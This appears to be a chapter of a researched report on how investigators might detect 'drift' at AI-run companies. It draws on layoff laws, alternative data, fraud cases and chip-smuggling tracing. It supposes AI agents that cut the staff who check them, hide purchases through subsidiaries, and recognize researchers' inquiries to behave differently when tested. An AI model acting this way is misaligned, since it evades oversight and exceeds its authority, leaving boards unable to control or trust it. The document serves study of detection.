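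Some public statements are more credible than marketing. In its annual report of June 2026, the software company Oracle disclosed that its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000, and wrote that adopting AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce." Investors can sue over a false statement in that document. The disclosure was unusually frank, but Oracle didn't say how many of the 21,000 jobs were lost to AI.

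An investigator can still compare what a company tells different audiences. If it tells shareholders that AI has replaced its claims staff but tells the state that automation played no part in the layoffs, at least one statement needs explaining. Such a discrepancy would be weak evidence of drift, because many companies whose boards are fully in charge seem to give similarly inconsistent accounts.

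### New duties to report

Several states have decided that a checkbox is not enough. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on September 30, 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), covers mass layoffs, closures and relocations caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation. Employers must give notice of the number, occupation and location of the jobs lost, the tasks that will be automated, and the type of AI system. They must also state at the top of the notice that it is for a technology displacement. The state will publish summaries of the notices and quarterly totals. The text sets no start date, which in California usually means January 1, but Giella reports that the law takes effect in July 2027.

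The duty applies only at sites that employ at least 75 people, and a mass layoff means 50 or more people laid off within 30 days. The employer also decides whether AI was a substantial cause, so the incentives that led New York employers to leave the box unchecked may lead California employers to leave AI out of their notices. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), the new law doesn't change the existing penalties, which are at most $500 a day.

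A company can also automate without laying anyone off, by not replacing people who leave. Earlier drafts of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have required a notice whenever AI led an employer to stop hiring for an occupation. Legislators dropped that requirement. Instead, the state's employment department must report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028, and may recommend such a notice at that point. Until then, job postings are the main public sign of this kind of automation.

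Connecticut, the third state on Giella's list, has required employers since October 2026 to say in their layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change.

New York's legislature went further in June 2026, when it passed the AI Labor Information Act. The act would apply to every publicly traded company doing business in the state and every other business there with more than 50 employees. The bill's text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would have them estimate each year how many people AI had displaced, how many it had led them to hire, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it, and describe how people oversee the AI. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to decide. The bill's sponsors were still urging her to sign in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor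 Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Giella's article of December 3 mentions only the checkbox for New York, which suggests that she hadn't signed by then. In November she vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI systems warn users about errors, as Clark reports in *Full list* (2026), so she may not sign this one. If she does, the first reports are due on March 1, 2027.

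Critics doubt that the numbers would mean much. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, says that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and that the bill doesn't distinguish between the two. The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* objects that reporting could expose companies' methods to competitors, even though the state would publish only aggregate data.

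Kertai's objection is a good one, and because the data would be aggregated, nobody outside the labor department could look up the second insurer. But the state would break the totals down by industry, region and size of business, so an investigator could learn roughly how many insurers had automated heavily. At present she has to guess that number, which is most of what she needs to estimate how often an innocent company shows a falling headcount.

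### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies disclose automation more readily, since it advertises their product. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its estimate for August was that Claude led 26% of its research and development work. These figures are compatible because the first covers only code, while the second covers whole tasks, including choosing what to build and judging whether it works. But a reader who saw only the first figure would think the company far more automated than a reader who saw only the second.

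Neither figure shows who decides what the company does. Layoff notices wouldn't show much about a company like this either, because a company that automates while it grows doesn't need to lay anyone off. Chan and colleagues warn that headcount may rise until automation is nearly complete, and their warning applies most strongly to the companies furthest along in automating.

### The jobs that matter most for drift

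Total headcount shows how much work people still do, but for drift it matters more whether anyone still compares what the organization does with what its principals authorized. A fairly small group does this. Internal auditors test whether payments followed the rules, lawyers review contracts before anyone signs them, and compliance staff check conduct against laws and internal limits. The corporate secretary's office prepares the board's papers and keeps the minutes, so it knows what the directors approved.

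The history of fraud supports giving these jobs extra weight. In 2002 internal auditors at WorldCom, a US telephone company, found that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments, which inflated its profits. They reported this to the board's audit committee, and the company collapsed within weeks. Dismissing that one team, in a company with tens of thousands of employees, would have protected the fraud much more than dismissing half of the salespeople.

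Suppose each insurer had 150 people in these functions before it automated. The first now has 140, while the second has 20 because its agents found that contract review was slow. If the two are otherwise identical, the second has 4,380 employees instead of 4,500. The most important difference between them therefore changes revenue per employee by only 3%, from $1.40 million at the first to $1.44 million at the second.

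A company can cut its checking staff without having drifted. A board may lawfully decide that AI should audit the accounts, and some AI auditors will be better than the people they replace. The investigator should ask who the new auditors answer to. The check may still work if they report to the audit committee and the committee can have someone else test their work, but it probably doesn't if the purchasing agents configure them. The investigator should treat an unexplained cut as a reason to examine the company's contracts more closely.

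### Can postings show the loss?

Postings record whom a company wants to hire, so lost positions show up only as missing ads, which are hard to interpret in a small department. Suppose the insurer's 30 internal auditors have the same turnover as its other staff, and it normally advertises four audit jobs a year. If vacancies arise at random, the probability of a year with no ads is e⁻⁴, or about 2%, so the investigator would be right to take note of such a year.

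After automation, however, the first insurer advertises only a fifth as many jobs of every kind. The expected number of audit ads falls to 0.8 a year, and the probability of seeing none rises to e⁻⁰·⁸, or 45%. The method therefore loses its power when the company automates, which is when she most wants to use it. She can recover some of that power by counting audit, legal, compliance and board support ads together. She would still expect four of these a year, so the probability of seeing none would again be about 2%.

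The calculation assumes that the company advertises these jobs. If it fills them through recruiters, promotes people from claims, or hires an accounting firm for its internal audits, the ads would stop although the checking continued. An increase in ads can mislead too, since companies often hire compliance staff after a regulator catches them doing something wrong. The wording of an ad may be more informative than the number of ads. An ad for a head of internal audit often states who the job reports to, and a change from "the audit committee" to "the vice president of operations" would be a reason to ask why.

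A public company must file an 8-K when certain senior officers leave, including its principal accounting officer. Many lawyers and auditors also keep public career profiles, so an investigator can list the people who listed themselves as the insurer's auditors a year ago and see where they work now. Profiles go out of date, but a former auditor has little reason to hide a new job.

California's new notices could be even better evidence, because the employer has to list the occupations it is automating. A notice that listed 25 compliance analysts alongside 400 claims clerks would be direct evidence from the employer that AI had taken over part of the checking. The state will publish only a summary, but affected workers and local officials also receive the full notice, and a journalist may be able to get a copy from them. An insurer that dismissed only its 30 auditors would not have to give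 notice, because the threshold is 50 workers.

The investigator can't see the second insurer's purchasing records, but a former auditor who reviewed its contracts may remember which month the leases stopped arriving and whether anyone told the board.

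## Checking a company's claims against independent data

If the former auditor won't talk, the investigator can still test the company's public claims against alternative data, which is information about a company from sources other than its own reports. Examples include card payments, web traffic, satellite images and counts of shop visitors. Investors buy such data to predict earnings, but it can also expose a false claim.

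### From a claim to a measurement

An outsider checking a company's claims starts with one that would leave countable evidence if it were true. "We put customers first" is too vague to check, but "We settle 90% of cargo claims within ten days" can be checked with freight brokers, who submit those claims and know when the money arrives.

Next she needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the insurer. She should draw her own sample of brokers, because the insurer could pick satisfied ones if she asked it for a list. The sample should have about the same mix of regions, cargo and broker sizes as the insurer's business, and she should decide how to treat missing records before she sees any results.

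Then she compares the two figures. Suppose 78% of 400 randomly chosen claims met the ten-day limit. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 400) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between 78% and 90%. Different definitions might explain it, because the insurer may start counting when its file is complete, while the broker may start when he sends the claim. She should ask about that before accusing anyone.

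### Luckin Coffee

Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in May 2019. It reported that its average store sold 444 items a day in the third quarter, and its share price rose more than 160% in a little over two months. On January 31, 2020, Muddy Waters, an American short seller, posted an 89-page report that called Luckin a fraud, and the shares fell 11% that day. Muddy Waters had received the report unsigned, found it credible and bet that Luckin's share price would fall, according to The China Project's *Luckin Coffee denies fraud allegations that sent stock price tumbling* (2020).

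The anonymous report *Luckin Coffee* (2020) describes how 92 full-time and 1,418 part-time workers filmed Luckin's stores from opening to closing and counted the customers who collected an order. For deliveries, they counted the bags that couriers carried out. The report excluded any day with more than ten minutes of missing footage, which eliminated almost half of the attempts. Footage was sometimes missing because Luckin's staff had asked the observer to leave. The final sample covered 981 store-days from 620 stores, or 11,260 hours of video.

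Stores averaged 251.2 orders on weekdays and 199.4 on weekend days, and some closed for part of the weekend. That gives:

(5 × 251.2 + 1.79 × 199.4) ÷ 7 = 230.4 orders per day

The 25,843 receipts collected from 10,119 customers averaged 1.14 items per order, which converts the order count into about 263 items a day. The receipts also showed what customers had actually paid.

| | Luckin's figure, third quarter | Outside measurement | Overstatement |
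|---|---|---|---|
| Items per store per day | 444 | 263 | 69% |
| Net price per item | 11.2 yuan | 9.97 yuan | 12% |
| Sales per store per day (the first two rows multiplied) | 4,973 yuan | 2,622 yuan | 90% |

Sampling error could not have produced a gap that large. Even if the typical spread between stores was 200 orders a day, the margin of error with 620 stores would be about 16 orders, or 18 items. A biased sample was the greater risk. The stores were chosen to match the whole chain by city and type of location, and the discarded days came from a similar mix. Older stores made up 77% of the sample but only 59% of the chain. They probably sell more, so this should have favored Luckin.

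The authors filmed in the fourth quarter and January but compared the result with Luckin's third-quarter figure, which weakens the comparison. To check whether the difference in timing mattered, they used data on Luckin's app, which had 11% fewer daily users per store in the third quarter than during filming. If sales followed app use, Luckin's third-quarter figure was even further from the truth than the comparison showed.

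Luckin's fake sales brought in no cash, so it also had to fake something that would explain the missing money. The report suggested that Luckin did this by overstating its advertising spending. Luckin reported spending 382 million yuan on advertising in the third quarter, but a firm that tracks advertisements found only about 46 million yuan's worth on Luckin's main advertising network.

Luckin denied everything, but in early April it admitted that it had vastly overstated its sales, according to The Wire China's *The Big China Short* (2020). It confirmed that its chief operating officer and others had fabricated more than $300 million in sales, according to Daily Coffee News' *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million to Settle SEC Fraud Charges* (2020). In December Luckin agreed to pay a $180 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's charges. The SEC's *Luckin Coffee Agrees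 to Pay $180 Million Penalty to Settle Accounting Fraud* (2020) alleges that related parties made the false purchases, and that employees inflated expenses by more than $190 million and built a fake operations database to hide the purchases.

The SEC says Luckin overstated its revenue by 45% for the period to September 30, 2019. This is apparently a share of the reported figure, which would explain why it is far below the 90% in the table. Luckin's internal investigation found about 0.70 billion yuan of fabricated sales in a quarter when the company had reported 1.54 billion. On the same basis, the anonymous authors' measurements imply 47%, though such a close match must be partly luck. They also missed the start of the fraud, which they dated from the third quarter and the SEC dates from April at the latest.

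One of Luckin's claims, its number of stores, was true. The reported number matched the company's weekly announcements of new openings. An investigator who had checked only this figure, the easiest to verify, would have been reassured.

### When outsiders get it wrong

Luckin also found a way to mislead people who were checking its sales. Each store gave its orders pick-up numbers in sequence, so an investor could buy a coffee at opening time and another at closing time, then subtract to get the day's orders. In November 2019 store managers received a notice that the numbers would start to skip. *Luckin Coffee* compares order counts from pick-up numbers with counts from video on 151 store-days. The pick-up numbers overstated the video count by 106 orders on average, so anyone who relied on them would have found apparent support for false accounts.

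Professional skeptics made mistakes about Luckin too. Citron Research, another short seller, defended the company (Ding, 2020, *Luckin Refutes Short Seller's Fraud Allegations*). Citron cited app downloads and conversations with competitors, which were independent of Luckin's accounts but didn't measure how much coffee Luckin sold.

The short seller Muddy Waters was wrong about Olam, a commodity trader in Singapore. In November 2012 it compared Olam to Enron and predicted that the company would probably fail. Olam survived, and in 2014 Singapore's state investor Temasek led an offer for its shares at well above their price before Muddy Waters criticized the company. Short sellers have a motive to do expensive research, but also to publish it before they are sure.

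An AI-run organization could mislead testers more easily than Luckin did. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. An AI agent that handles every customer could learn to recognize a researcher's inquiry and give it special care. Records from ordinary customers, such as Luckin's receipts, are harder to manipulate because the company served those customers before it knew that anyone would check.

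### Wirecard

Good evidence doesn't help much if the authorities distrust the people who bring it. Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed large profits from partners in Asia and the Middle East. In early 2019 the Financial Times published detailed allegations of false accounting. When one of its reporters visited the address of a supposed partner in the Philippines, she found the home of a retired seaman and his family.

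BaFin, the German financial regulator, banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists for suspected market manipulation. In June 2020 it emerged that €1.9 billion was missing (Commercial Payments International, *ESMA find loopholes in German supervision of Wirecard’s financial reporting*), and Wirecard collapsed within days.

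ESMA (2020), the EU's securities regulator, found deficiencies in how Germany had supervised Wirecard's reporting. BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investors' association, complained that ESMA's review had not looked at how BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, handled press warnings. The criminal trial has taken years. Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has claimed that he was a victim, but in September 2026 the judges called that claim baseless, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). The court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027 (Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026)).

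BaFin had some reason to be suspicious, since short sellers do sometimes spread false stories, but it could have sent someone to the seaman's house. An outsider who suspects drift will have less evidence than the Financial Times had, and the company will probably offer a plausible answer within the hour, so she should publish checks that a doubtful official can repeat.

### Do managers behave better when outsiders can measure them?

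In *Big Data as a Governance Mechanism*, Zhu (2019) studied what happened when vendors began selling satellite images and records of online purchases to investors. She told Knowledge at Wharton that she compared companies that sell to consumers, which such data covers well, with related companies that don't sell to consumers. Share prices began to reflect future earnings sooner. Managers also traded less on what they privately knew about their own companies, and they invested more efficiently. Zhu's 2018 thesis attributes the drop in trading to managers losing their advantage, because the price already reflected much of what they knew.

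This discipline works because the share price affects the managers' own money. An AI purchasing agent owns no shares, so it would respond only if its instructions or training made it care about the price. The data is also expensive. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* notes that the typical buyers of satellite data are select hedge funds, which have no particular reason to tell the public what they see.

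A Chinese study, *Alternative Data as an External Governance Mechanism* (Li, Wang and Zhao, 2025), compared companies' reported revenue with online sales figures that the data company WIND had collected since 2015 but released only in December 2018. Before the release, companies with larger gaps between the two were more likely to have committed fraud, but the effect was small. A gap one standard deviation larger went with a 1.08% higher probability of fraud, against a base rate of 18.9%. Even if 1.08% means percentage points, the probability rises only to about 20%, so most companies on a list of those with large gaps would have no known fraud.

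After WIND published the data, the gaps shrank and became less closely related to fraud. Li and colleagues conclude that managers manipulated less once outsiders could check. Some managers may have instead manipulated figures that WIND didn't track, and a company that drifts could do the same. It is therefore better to keep a test private until after the measurement.

### Who exposes fraud, and how much stays hidden

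Reports like the one on Luckin bring a fairly small share of frauds to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management or board. The last column below is a judgment about what would change if AI did most of the work.

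| Who exposed it | Share of the 152 cases | At an AI-run organization |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Far fewer of them |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | Still interested, if drift would hurt the share price |
| Analysts | About 14% | Still there, but AI may write what management tells them |
| Journalists | 13% | Fewer insiders to call |
| Industry regulators | 13% | Can still demand records, which AI may have written |
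| Auditors | 10.5% | Likewise |
| SEC | 7% | Likewise |

The share of cases credited to short sellers is partly a guess, because short sellers often hide their role. Dyck and colleagues credited them with a case whenever bets against the company had been exceptionally high in the three months before the case became public.

Employees did best because they came across the evidence through their work. Money also helped. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Among employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Employees who reported drift that breaks no law would face the same risks without a reward.

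Studies of exposed frauds leave out the ones that nobody found. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated that number from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large listed companies had used Andersen, and after November 2001 new auditors, journalists and short sellers all went through their accounts. Earlier research had found Andersen's clients no worse than others. If they had committed fraud equally often, then any extra frauds that came to light among them were ones that normal scrutiny would have missed:

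share of frauds normally detected = exposure rate at other companies ÷ exposure rate at former Andersen clients

If, for example, frauds emerged at 2% of other companies and 6% of Andersen's former clients, normal scrutiny would catch a third of frauds. The actual estimate was also about a third, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%. It is an upper limit, because some frauds at Andersen's former clients may have gone undetected even under closer scrutiny. On this basis, about 10% of large US companies were committing securities fraud in an average year. These are alleged frauds, since nearly all such cases settle before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive.

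The method would be hard to repeat for drift. Suppose an AI model that runs purchasing at hundreds of companies was found to have diverted money at one of them. The other companies would come under the same suspicion as Andersen's clients, but they might in fact have more drift than average, because the model they share could be the cause.

There is no reason to expect outsiders to detect drift more reliably than they detect fraud. Fraud is a crime and usually costs somebody money, yet the thousands of professionals who look for it still miss about two cases in three.

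### False claims about AI

In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million from investors after telling them that Nate's AI could complete a purchase on any online store. The prosecutors allege that Nate's actual automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors, many of them in a call center in the Philippines, filled in the orders by hand. The SEC had brought a milder case that January against Presto Automation, whose drive-through ordering system still needed human help with most orders.

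Claims like these are exposed because human labor is hard to hide. Somebody has to recruit and pay the workers, and any of them can call a reporter. The news site The Information described Nate's manual work in 2022, almost three years before the charges. A customer could also have tested the app by checking for delays. If 200 workers need five minutes for each order, they can complete 2,400 orders an hour, and any orders beyond that during a holiday sale have to wait. Software can slow down under heavy demand too, but a slowdown caused by a typhoon in Manila would suggest that people there were processing the orders.

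An AI-run organization is more likely to make the opposite claim, that people make decisions that its AI actually makes. There is then no hidden workforce to find, because the people who sign off exist and may believe they decided.

What an outsider can sometimes test is whether they had time. In 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, after software had flagged them. Cigna disputed the account. ProPublica had internal records, but a rough version of the calculation needs only the number of decisions and the number of reviewers:

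minutes per decision = reviewers × working hours per year × 60 ÷ decisions per year

If the freight insurer decides 900,000 claims a year and employs 30 reviewers who each work 1,800 hours, the reviewers have an average of 3.6 minutes per claim. With three reviewers, the average would be 22 seconds, and the company's statement that an employee studies every file would be false. More time per file wouldn't prove much, since a reviewer with an hour for each one can still approve whatever the AI recommends.

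Outsiders can also check when a company's decisions change. Suppose a broker submits hundreds of claims a month to an insurer, and the insurer's decisions suddenly change the week its software supplier releases a new model. If the staff and the published rules stayed the same, the model is probably deciding. This would reveal what Kokotajlo calls decision-handoff, but the board might have approved of it.

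### Claims that nobody outside can measure

The second insurer might make all of the following claims in public:

| Claim | Outside consequence | Who could check it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We settle 90% of cargo claims within ten days" | Payments arrive | Brokers | Almost everything about drift |
| "We are leasing less space" | Fewer leases | Landlords, county offices | Who ordered any new lease |
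| "Our computing power goes into claims" | Electricity and cloud use that fit the number of claims | Utilities, cloud providers | What the chips compute |
| "An employee reviews every denial" | Enough staff hours | Former staff | Whether the employee ever disagrees |
| "An executive approves every contract above $5 million" | A signature | The other party to the contract | Whether she understood what she signed |
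| "We chose this supplier for its price" | Higher rival bids | Losing bidders | The real reason |
| "The board sets our strategy" | None | Nobody outside | Whether it is true |

Outsiders with patience and money can check the claims near the top, which concern what the company does. The claims that matter most for drift are near the bottom and concern who decided and why. For example, outsiders could use alternative data to find that the second insurer leases more space than it says, but not to learn whether the directors had knowingly approved the warehouse.

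An investigator can learn a little more by asking about refusals. If people really supervise the agents, they must sometimes turn a proposal down, so a company that claims close supervision should be able to say how often its executives rejected a contract last year. The answer would be a self-report, but suppliers could help check it. A supplier who spent a month negotiating with the insurer's agents before an executive said no would probably remember it.

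## Finding concealed purchases: lessons from nonproliferation and sanctions enforcement

A company that hides a purchase makes no claim about it for an investigator to test. Officials who enforce export controls and sanctions have half a century of experience with buyers who hide their identity. These buyers get machine tools, fuel and AI chips through companies that appear unconnected to them, much as the second insurer leased its warehouse through a chain of new subsidiaries.

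### How investigators find a hidden buyer

Investigators looking for a hidden nuclear program start by listing what the program can't do without. A country that enriches uranium in centrifuges needs unusually strong materials for rotors that survive extreme speeds, machines that can shape those materials precisely, and electronics to control the motors. Few factories make such things. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has published lists of them since 1978, and its members require export licenses for them.

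Officials then get to know the few suppliers of these choke-point goods and ask them to report unusual inquiries. A supplier knows its regular customers and what they do with its products, so it may notice a stranger who orders the wrong quantity or shows no interest in installation.

The next step is to compare the order with the buyer's stated business. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never taken part in a real estate deal, bought Nvidia chips for illegal export to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes Chinese financing filings that show the AI developer Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from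 a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

Finally, investigators look for links between buyers that claim to be unrelated. A careful buyer can avoid shared addresses and directors, so a shared shipper or bank is often better evidence. A freight company that will repack servers in unmarked boxes is harder to replace than a front company, and several fronts may use the same one. Outsiders usually learn of a shared bank account only after a court case.

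### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts. Pakistani buyers then approached those companies through agents and trading firms. They bought steel tubes in the Netherlands and vacuum valves in Switzerland. In Britain they bought inverters, which control the speed of electric motors.

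The inverters attracted attention first. In 1978 Frank Allaun, a British member of Parliament, asked the government about them, reportedly after a middleman who had lost the business tipped him off. By 1979 journalists had reported much of what Khan had done in the Netherlands, but Pakistan kept buying.

From 1987, Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, ordered thousands of parts from an engineering factory in Malaysia, which said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, American and British intelligence arranged for a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to divert to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge parts for Libya in five containers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television four months later, after his network had been selling for about 16 years.

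Open records showed that somebody in Pakistan was offering to sell nuclear equipment, but not who was buying. In 2000 Pakistan's commerce ministry published a newspaper advertisement explaining how to apply to export such equipment, including centrifuges, and Khan's laboratory handed out brochures at an arms fair. Information about the buyers came from intelligence and insiders. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer at the Malaysian factory, later said that he had worked with the CIA. Western intelligence had also watched Khan for years before it acted, partly to learn more about his customers, so the network was not completely hidden for all 16 years.

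### Billions of dollars' worth of servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send American AI servers to China without a license. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A shipping company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on. Servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

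The three defendants are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro; a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Sun pleaded guilty in October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Supermicro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it too.

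Supermicro's compliance staff had been suspicious. According to the indictment summarized in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), they put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew. Liaw and the Taiwan manager allegedly got the holds lifted, found a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data center space. When auditors came to count the servers, they saw thousands of non-working replicas. Before a later government inspection, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to loosen the labels so that they could move them.

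An outsider might have noticed the missing data centers without seeing any of this. Grunewald cites reporting that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok company, and calculates that its servers would have needed over 100 MW. All of Thailand's data centers together have only a few hundred megawatts of capacity. A little-known company with that much equipment should have had a very large building and a large grid connection. Checking electricity use could also reveal replicas, which can fool an auditor who counts boxes but use no power.

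Suppliers did better in another case, which prosecutors announced the same month. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, placed in the name of a Thai company. The man placing the order later asked the server maker to copy two associates on an email about a compliance review. The server maker replied that one associate's company was in China and that it was "odd" nobody from the Thai company was copied. The chip maker then tried to verify the Thai customer and failed, and the sale collapsed even though the buyers had paid over $20 million. Nvidia and Supermicro alerted federal investigators, according to The Daily Signal's account of the criminal complaint.

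Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its checks work well (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). The checks worked on these buyers, but we can't tell from a refused order how many others got through. Such checks are also much weaker when someone senior at the seller wants the sale.

| Source of evidence | Khan network | Servers in the $2.5 billion case |
|---|---|---|
| Open records | Press reports from 1979; the advertisement and brochures of 2000 | Too little data center capacity for the orders |
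| Suppliers and middlemen | The reported tip about inverters in 1978 | Holds and audits by Supermicro's compliance staff |
| Insiders | An engineer at the Malaysian factory | Sun's guilty plea, after the charges |
| Intelligence and law enforcement | Years of surveillance, then the seizure at sea | Messages, false documents and video |

In both cases open records could have raised a question, but people with private access supplied the proof.

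### The UN panel on North Korea

The best record of public investigation into hidden trade comes from the Panel of Experts on North Korea, which the UN Security Council created in 2009. The panel had eight experts for most of its 15 years. They combined ship-tracking data, satellite images and company registers with information that governments chose to share, and they published the names of ships, companies and bankers.

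A typical investigation began with a seizure. In 2016 a government intercepted an air shipment of military radios from China to Eritrea, in boxes labeled Glocom. Glocom's website advertised the radios and gave a Malaysian address, but no company of that name was registered in Malaysia. Details on the website led investigators to two companies that did exist, and the UN panel concluded that a North Korean firm was behind them. The website was public before the seizure, but nobody had much reason to examine it.

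The panel couldn't compel answers, and governments often ignored its letters. Nobody knows what share of North Korea's illicit trade the panel found. North Korea carried out four nuclear tests while the panel operated, though the panel's job was only to report violations, and governments were responsible for stopping them.

Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April. That October, 11 countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military trade between North Korea and Russia. The new team doesn't need Russia's or China's agreement to publish, but it lacks the UN's authority. Readers also have to trust the 11 governments, which supply much of its evidence.

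### Screening trade data

A sale across a border should appear in two countries' statistics, so investigators can look for mismatches. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists one from September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Importers have little reason to hide chips from Chinese customs, because selling restricted chips is legal in China. Epoch AI describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Some of the gap could have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country or officials using different product codes.

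Trade records have also raised doubts about a supplier's account. Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in June 2025. But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation that found at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Malaysian records of Megaspeed's imports for November 2025. The records don't show who sold the chips or where they went next.

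Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by then. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centers, it found about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the rest in other warehouses, but didn't give a number. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Reporters had found two employees at its Singapore office when they visited in 2025.

C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that traces illicit networks, searched six months of government records and counted only the chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. It expects the true volume to be higher. Such records can be quite specific, as in Yang (2026), *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

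It is unclear how often such screening flags innocent purchases. The closest measurement is for ordinary customs fraud. In 2020 Sundong Kim and colleagues tested DATE, a machine learning model that ranks import declarations by how suspicious they look. Of the 1% it ranked highest, 92.7% were fraudulent, so about 7 in 100 were false alarms. But importers commonly understate the value of their goods, and customs officers had already caught enough of them to train the model. Investigators know of perhaps a few dozen cases of chip smuggling, and there seems to be no published false-alarm rate for screening that looks for it.

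A screen's alarms are much less likely to be right when the offense is rare. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000,000 server shipments are illicit, and a screen flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 180 illicit shipments and about 10,000 legal ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are right. Investigators then check whether the buyers of the flagged shipments have a data center. If 80% of the flagged illicit shipments and 5% of the flagged legal ones went to buyers without one, 144 illicit shipments and about 500 legal ones remain, so about 22% of the suspected shipments are illicit. This is why investigators combine tests, though two tests help this much only if their errors are unrelated.

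### How many chips got through

Estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China vary widely:

| Estimate | What it covers | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

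These estimates agree more closely than one might expect, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, which multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the volume each one handles. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

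Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines the count of sellers with a second method, which starts from publicly alleged cases:

chips smuggled = alleged chips that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The alleged cases of chip smuggling to China add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine tenths of that, and the evidence against Megaspeed is disputed. If 150,000 of the total really reached China and a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the true figure is 600,000. At a detection rate of 10%, it would be 1.5 million, and at 80%, about 190,000. Epoch AI considers that whole range of rates plausible. Its middle value of 25% relies on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

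Outsiders can't tell whether they have found most of the trade or a tenth of it, even with billions of dollars at stake, prosecutors involved in several countries, and a physical product with serial numbers.

### The US rule of November 19, 2026

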